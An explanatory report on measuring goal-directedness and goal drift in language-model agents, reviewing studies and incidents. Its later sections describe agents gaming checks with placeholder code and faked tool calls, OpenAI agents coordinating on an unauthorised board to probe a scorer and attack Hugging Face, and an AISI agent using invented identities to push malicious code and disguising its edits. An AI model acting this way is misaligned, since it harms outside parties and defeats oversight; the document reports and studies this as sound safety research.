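A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than random choices.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by 10%, so it needed several measurements to get a good estimate. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers separately asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

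Suppose there are five blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two average 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17.2 cm and the model's real towers average 16.4 cm, the model scores

(16.4 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.64

A model that measures badly might have a predicted average of only 16.2 cm. If it reaches 16.2 cm, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

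The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Besides building the tall tower, the models had three tasks: dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building such towers while the program randomly altered some of their actions and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia text, and doing all of this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower scores because they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when building was part of a longer job.

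All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer context did not explain the drop.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities predicted. The models ranked similarly on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model.

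A low score has more than one explanation. Developers may train models to finish quickly and answer briefly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead of the one in the prompt. The method also assumes that a model knows how to combine the parts. The researchers read the logs and confirmed this for most runs. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the results of their own actions, so the published scores cover only models that much stronger ones have since replaced.

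### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Its measure compares two predictions of the system's choices. One assumes the system pursues a given goal with some level of competence, and the other assumes it chooses at random.

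Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction therefore gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. Random guessing gives it 0.5. The score is the difference in the average logarithm of the probability that each prediction gave to what the mouse did:

```
Goal-based prediction    0.8 x ln 0.8 + 0.2 x ln 0.2 = -0.50
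Random guessing          ln 0.5                      = -0.69
Score                    -0.50 - (-0.69)             =  0.19
```

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, but so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not separate effort from ability. Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell and identifies the correct side only 80% of the time, but always goes where it thinks the cheese is. Another always knows where the cheese is but bothers to fetch it only 80% of the time, and otherwise goes the other way. Their measure gives both mice 0.19. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the first mouse 1 and the second (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. But this formula requires a task that divides into parts, while researchers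 can also use the older measure to search a family of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour.

The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* used small grid worlds and no language models. MacDermott and colleagues explain that applying the measure to a language model's text would be pointless, because any system that always responds the same way is perfectly directed at producing those responses. Researchers must choose an outcome outside the text, such as the height of a tower, and may get a misleadingly low score if they choose the wrong one.

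*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internal states. The choice of goal and outcome does depend on the observer, but once both are fixed, two laboratories can run the same test and compare numbers. That is enough to check whether changing the model or the scaffold makes a difference.

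### Looking for the goal inside the network

An agent that heads the wrong way may have no goal, or it may be mistaken about where its goal is. To tell these apart, Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined the internal states of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through grid mazes (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time.

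The model's behaviour alone was fairly consistent with pursuing a goal. Accuracy fell as the mazes became larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key first and succeeded in every run.

After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress the association. We would expect this kind of mistake if the no-goals argument were right, since people in stories about locked rooms do pick up keys. But the model reached the exit in 98.9% of these runs, so the association rarely kept it from reaching its assigned goal.

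The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from gpt-oss-20b's internal numbers. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but it reconstructed the walls much less precisely. After the model had reasoned, accuracy across the whole map fell to 60%.

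Another set of probes predicted the model's moves, and the best one got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For plans of five or more moves, the internal states from before the reasoning were more informative, but the probe still got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Reasoning seems to shift what the network represents from a rough map and a vague longer plan to the choice of the next step. Some of the other information may by then be in the reasoning text, as it was for the models that needed their written working.

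Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the reconstructed maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map reconstructed by the probe, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze and not from a missing goal. However, about half of all moves in an open grid bring the model closer to any given square, so many wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real maze better overall than they matched the reconstructed map.

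A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers replaced parts of the internal state with values from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the values in every layer at once, at the positions of the maze text or just before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not affect its choices. The study therefore shows that the network contains information about the goal, but not that the map the probes found guides the moves.

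### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Agents may also start with the right goal and move away from it over a long run, which is known as goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulation where a model managed investments for a fictional firm, one quarter at a time. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the firm's investments. Later messages, including news of rivals' profits and emails from unhappy investors, put pressure on the model to abandon this goal, but none instructed it to do so.

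The available shares fell into two groups, one for each goal, so a program could score every purchase:

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure − share spent on it with pressure

If an agent spent 80% of its budget on low-emission shares without pressure and 60% with it, the drift would be 0.2. With a plain system prompt, the four models tested, two versions each of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, all drifted:

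| Assigned goal | Pressure towards | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | Lower emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | Higher profit | 0.25 to 0.37 |

Drift nearly disappeared when the agent was also told in the prompt that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one, so some of the original drift may have been a sensible reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager whose investors keep complaining about pollution might also conclude that the investors want something besides profit.

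In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later, then return to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Agents failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

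To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the conversation but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

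### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. The prompt was more explicit than the original, but GPT-4o mini still drifted with it, so at least part of the improvement comes from the newer models.

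The newer models did much worse after taking over from a weaker agent. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal, and then a newer model received the whole history and ran the fund for another ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In the hardest version, where the inherited history included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

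Sinha and colleagues saw something similar on their addition task, where models without trained reasoning made more mistakes after reading earlier ones. In another of their tests, Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal when its reasoning was off and usually switched to the new one when it was on. Since the model and the simulation were the same, this is good evidence that written reasoning can help an agent follow its instructions rather than its own earlier behavior. The result also matters for scaffolds, because many pass one model's history to another or replace a cheap model with a stronger one partway through a job.

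The result depends on the situation. In a simulated emergency department, the models had to put insured patients first while critically ill patients died in the queue and administrators urged them to consider medical need. Most newer models resisted the pressure, and most recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's drift. Sorting patients was simpler than running a fund, which may explain the difference. The experiment also shows that drift measures obedience rather than good conduct, since most people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the dying first.

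### Pressure towards the model's own values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on programming tasks. They used the OpenCode scaffold throughout and varied the instructions and the pressure to depart from them. In one experiment, the instructions for a payment service told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check. Comments in the code, supposedly from colleagues and auditors, urged it to repeat the check for security. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with 12 programming requests per run.

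GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it broke the instruction in every run. When the researchers swapped the two sides, so that the instructions required the extra check and the comments recommended speed, it showed no such drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also drifted towards protecting users' privacy, but hardly at all away from it. In the privacy experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy and sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it, as the comments suggested.

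An agent that simply copied whatever appeared in its context should drift equally in both directions. The asymmetry suggests that these models have preferences from training that the instructions do not completely override. The asymmetry does not refute the critics, who can say that a conscientious engineer in a story would also listen to the security team. A more practical objection is that some of the comments were presented as notices of mandatory legal requirements, which an employee might be right to follow.

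### Whether failures look like a wrong goal

If a capable agent had acquired the wrong goal, it should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele and colleagues tested whether failures look like this by running models at least 30 times on the same question and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a program that has to pass a single test, it works out as follows:

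| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A high value therefore does not mean that an agent fails often, only that it does not fail consistently.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from variance. Difficulty alone does not explain this. Among answers to the same question, the longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half but much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more consistent, or even less so, though this trend was noisy.

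Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. This is evidence against treating every failure on a long task as a sign of a hidden aim. It also gives some support to critics who think language models hold goals only loosely.

As in the mouse example, however, this measure can confuse a lack of ability with a wrong goal. A model that always misapplies the same grammar rule has a high bias but no wrong goal. METR's GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of its medium-length tasks, most likely because it couldn't do them. Varied failures don't rule out a steady goal either. A burglar who tries a different window every night, and often fails to get in, still has the same aim despite his inconsistent results. To detect that aim, researchers would have to score the results against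 the burglar's goal, but this study scored its models' results against the correct answer.

The tasks also had clear and appropriate targets. The researchers warn that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, consistent errors could make up most of the total error as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably.

A scaffold can reduce the variance in a model's errors without reducing the bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, but bias did not change. Averaging would thus make an agent pursue its aim more dependably, whether that aim is right or wrong. It is also of little use for irreversible actions.

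### Two tests of staying within the task

Two tests from September 2026 measured whether agents exceed their permissions, and they produced opposite rankings of the same two models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had attacked another company's systems. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it attacks anything outside the authorised target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted how often a model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that the victims will later install. AISI ran its test entirely in simulation, as TNW reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

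| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI | Completing an unrequested attack on other targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Safeguards do not obviously explain the disagreement. OpenAI ran its test without the protections it uses in its products, and AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

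Ability could explain part of it. OpenAI counted overstepping, while AISI counted completed attacks, and a model has to be both willing and able to complete one. Suppose one model attempts an attack in 50% of runs and succeeds in 12% of its attempts, while another attempts it in 30% and succeeds in 95%:

```
First model     0.50 x 0.12 = 6%
Second model    0.30 x 0.95 = 28.5%
```

The second model is less inclined to attack but completes nearly five times as many attacks. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so we can't conclude from AISI's figures that Astra is more inclined to overstep. The figures do show that it sometimes oversteps, despite the 0% in OpenAI's test.

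The situations differed as well. A model may respect an explicit list of permitted targets but still attack a system when doing so would help it finish its task. It may stop when a task looks impossible but carry on when it finds a way to complete it. Training may also have improved its behaviour more in situations that resemble the developer's test than in others, and it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, and the two organisations may have used different prompts, scaffolds and limits on how long the model could work. Without these details, a single percentage for how often a model exceeds its authority is hard to interpret.

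### Changing only the scaffold

Almost none of these experiments varied the scaffold alone. Everitt and colleagues used only the simple loop that the models needed to act. Arike and colleagues also used simple agents, and varied the goals and the pressure. Menon and colleagues mainly varied the model and its history. Saebo and colleagues used OpenCode throughout.

OpenAI's announcement comes closest to such a comparison. The company gave both models computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour and measured how often the models caused harmful or unintended results. It then added AutoReview, a safeguard that can block an action the model proposes.

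| Model | Without AutoReview | With AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

AutoReview prevented about four-fifths of Sol's bad results and a quarter of Astra's. Replacing Sol with Astra, without AutoReview, prevented almost nine-tenths of Sol's bad results. On this test, the better model helped more than the added check and left few bad results for the check to prevent. However, these are a company's figures for its own products, and they measure what the whole system did. A check that blocks a bad action can improve the result without changing what the model was trying to do.

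A scaffold can also make an agent drift from its task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. For example, a model that the scaffold assigns to verify answers may reject ones that already meet the user's needs, because it puts its role of admitting only answers that are certain ahead of the overall goal. This failure would look like any other in a success rate.

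To measure what a scaffold contributes to goal-directedness, researchers could extend Everitt and colleagues' method. They would need to run one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds and test its abilities separately in each, because a scaffold can change those too. Made-up results for the block tower, where random choices give 15 cm, show why:

| Scaffold | Predicted from abilities | Actual tower | Goal-directedness |
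|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 17.2 cm | 16.4 cm | 0.64 |
| Loop with a calculator for averaging measurements | 17.4 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.63 |
| Loop with a reminder to measure every block several times | 17.2 cm | 17.0 cm | 0.91 |

Both additions raise the tower. The calculator makes the agent more able, while the reminder gets it to use an ability it already had.

Such a study would also need to give every scaffold the same token budget, include pressure towards a competing goal, and count attempts separately from successes. It would need many runs of each task to distinguish consistent pursuit of a goal from chance. It would also need to test several models, since a reminder that helps a careless model may do nothing for one that already measures every block ten times.

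## Agents observed in long and real use

Agents in real use often work for longer and on messier jobs than agents in experiments. Records of this work can show that a behaviour occurs and in what setting, but they rarely show whether the model, the scaffold or the instructions caused it, because hardly anyone repeats the whole job with only one of those changed. They are also less clear evidence about an agent's aims than a laboratory test of goal-directedness, because an aim may come from the instructions, from the agent's inference about the task, or from something that happened during the run.

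### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

*Scaffolded LLMs*, a forum post from 2023, describes Auto-GPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, as chains of model calls connected to outside components, such as a memory that holds a list of tasks. BabyAGI worked roughly like this:

1. Take the first task from the list.
2. Call the model to do it, and store the result.
3. Call the model to add new tasks suggested by the result.
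4. Call the model to put the list in order, then start again.

Suppose a model planning a birthday party finishes the task "find a venue" and adds "compare venue prices" and "check the parking at each venue". If it adds two tasks each time it finishes one, a list that started with one task has 11 after ten are finished, and nothing outside the model checks whether the planning has progressed. The program can also repeat a search because the earlier result is no longer in the prompt. GPT-4 originally had a context window of 8,192 tokens, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V4's.

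Programming agents still use a similar loop, but their models are trained to use tools, and the agents can run tests to check their work. Since Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simple ReAct loop as in Claude Code, better models probably account for much of the improvement since 2023.

Auto-GPT could also go beyond its instructions. According to *Scaffolded LLMs*, the tax lawyer Dan Neidle said he asked it to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it then tried to report them to the UK tax authority, which he had not asked it to do. It need not have cared about tax avoidance to do this, because telling the authorities is a likely next step in most stories about someone who uncovers dubious schemes. A single anecdote cannot show whether it would have kept trying if the first attempt had failed.

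### From assisted Pokémon to the screen alone

Video games make it easier to compare generations of models, because the game stays the same even when the scaffold changes. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a scaffold that read the game's memory and gave the model a text description of the map. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Blue's sister game, with a vision-only scaffold, so Sol had to work out from the picture the information that Gemini's scaffold had supplied as text.

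This is real progress, but the runs came from different companies and were not a controlled comparison. Pokémon is also among the best-documented games, so both models' training data probably included many walkthroughs. Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, though partly because of the scaffold.

Walkthroughs are less of a worry with another game, Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended. OpenAI points to a run in which Sol, working in Codex, beat a randomised daily challenge in the game. Sol may still have known the first Slay the Spire well, and one win is not enough to estimate a success rate.

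The aim in these runs was to win the game. Finishing Pokémon shows that a system can keep working at a task for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence of long-range planning, because the game supplies most of the plan. The game blocks the road until the player has beaten the right opponent or found the right item, so it steers a player who keeps exploring and winning fights towards the end.

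### Porting half a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude Code in May 2026 to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Sumner had created Bun in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Small mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks, and the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes.

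The original had 535,496 lines of code. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each a prompting loop for one stage of the work. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 ran at once. The port would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

In a typical loop, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught several serious errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

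Sumner was the only engineer supervising the port, and he made the main decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and stay close to the structure of the old code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and that discussion became a written guide for the agents. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he monitored the output, and when something went wrong he usually had Claude change the loop instead of fixing the code by hand.

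He needed to do this several times. About two minutes into the full translation, agents working in the same copy of the code began running commands that interfered with each other's work, so he banned those commands in the workflow. Later, when told to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met his request but wasn't what he wanted. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

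Bun's test suite was just as important. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the old and new versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million checks. Over two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The team has since fixed them.

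Few projects start with a working program that defines the correct behaviour and a million checks to test the new code against it, and someone designing a new product has neither. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can do a very large amount of work when a good verifier exists, but much weaker evidence about what they can do without one.

Sumner set the overall goal, and the agents had to infer the details, sometimes wrongly, as with the placeholders. But each agent handled only a small piece of the 11-day port, while the workflows, the tests and Sumner kept track of the whole. In this respect the project resembles MAKER's million-move puzzle, although fixing a compiler error is much harder than moving a disk.

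Nobody repeated the port with an older model or without the reviewers, so it is unclear how much the model and the reviewers each contributed. Sumner also works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. His claim that Claude Code now runs on the Rust version has some outside support, because Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any official release.

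### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, during a July 2026 test of hacking ability, a much larger group of agents from OpenAI worked together to break into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI.

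In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which they did not intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

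The attack developed out of attempts to pass the test:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score.
2. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag without breaking into the target.
3. They had read the paper about ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.
4. They began large joint projects to find out how the scorer worked and to fool it. One of these led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs.

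The agents expected a check that OpenAI had not included. They could have submitted the flag and passed, so the attack depended on a false belief about the scoring.

Early reports gave a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. It examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, many of which had more than one motive:

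| Motive for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. Fortune's account was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. METR used other AI agents to sort the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully, so small differences in the table mean little.

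OpenAI gave the agents the aim of passing the test, but they developed the aim of investigating the scorer as they worked. Under the instructions, only the specified weakness counted. The agents discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it, so misunderstanding it is not a good explanation for their actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

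A reader commenting on a Planned Obsolescence essay by one of the investigators suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator could all help with that. This account still involves pursuing a goal, but it needs no secret aim, and it explains most of what happened.

It explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. Several ran experiments that would probably end their chance of passing but might reveal something about the scorer. One had a very large budget left and agreed to do this only after other agents urged it to. Many of these agents were risking less than it seems, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having seen the flag. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests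 on the board as instructions.

The board may have had a strong influence. Of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. An agent that reads hundreds of messages about a shared project may continue the project, much as Menon and colleagues' trading agents continued the drift they inherited. However, the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one recognised it as malicious and declined to take part.

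To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same models without the board, without the collaboration training, or with only solvable tasks. METR could not query the research model, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to determine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged such behaviour.

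Transcripts of agents' work are less reliable than ordinary logs. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained tool calls that agents had faked, though all the fakes it found were small, obvious tests. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was assessing, and says it could not rule out deliberate deception.

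The setting was unusual too, since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, a different scaffold might have stopped the attack without changing what the models tried to do.

### The UK's 122 runs

Later in July, a smaller incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had also given the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

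| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. The difference is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A single Mythos agent took most of the 19 actions in one long sequence.

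In that sequence, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer who had to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete the task it had been set. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, so the deception arose as a means of solving the challenge. The agent also had no specific instruction against using the open internet in this way or manipulating people, whereas OpenAI's agents were working around an explicit rule.

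Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. In those runs, going beyond the scope may have been a reasonable response to a bad instruction. But agents also did this in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior.

Another possibility is that the agent thought the people it contacted were part of the exercise. The networks it was attacking were simulated, and a character in a hacking exercise might well invent a false identity. AISI has found mixed evidence about whether the agent knew its actions were real. Whether it knew matters for judging its intentions, but would have made little difference to the maintainer if he had approved the code.

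AISI could test these explanations by repeating the challenge in a fully simulated internet, with corrected prompts and no messages left over from earlier runs. Half the runs would include an explicit ban on contacting outsiders. If the ban stopped the behaviour, a missing instruction would plausibly explain much of it. If agents contacted outsiders despite the ban and a solvable task, the instructions would be a much weaker explanation.
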